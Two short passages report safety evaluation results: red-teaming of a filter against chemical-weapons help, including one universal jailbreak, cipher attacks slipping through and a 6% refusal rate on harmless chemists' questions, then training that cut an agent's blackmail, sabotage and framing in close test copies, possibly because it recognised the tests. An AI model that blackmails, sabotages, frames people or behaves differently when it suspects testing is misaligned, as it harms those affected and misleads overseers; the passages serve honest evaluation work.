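> This filter blocks detailed help with making chemical weapons. It should stop a person who can send any text from one public account but cannot see the filter's scores. In November 2026, ten experienced outside testers attacked it for 400 hours, revising their prompts after each refusal. They found one universal jailbreak, after 310 hours. When the developer left ciphers out of the training data, 9% of cipher attacks got through. The filter blocks 6% of harmless questions from working chemists. Nobody has tested it against attackers with many accounts or against questions spread over several conversations. It does not cover biological weapons or any other subject.

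And for training against misbehavior by an agent, using the results for near copies of the blackmail test in *Teaching Claude Why*:

Training on scenarios that closely resemble our three tests cut the average rate of blackmail, sabotage and framing in those tests from 22% to about 1%. It did not reduce misbehavior in a broader audit. The tests involved no attacker, and the model may have recognized them as tests, so the 1% is not an estimate of how often it would misbehave in real use.
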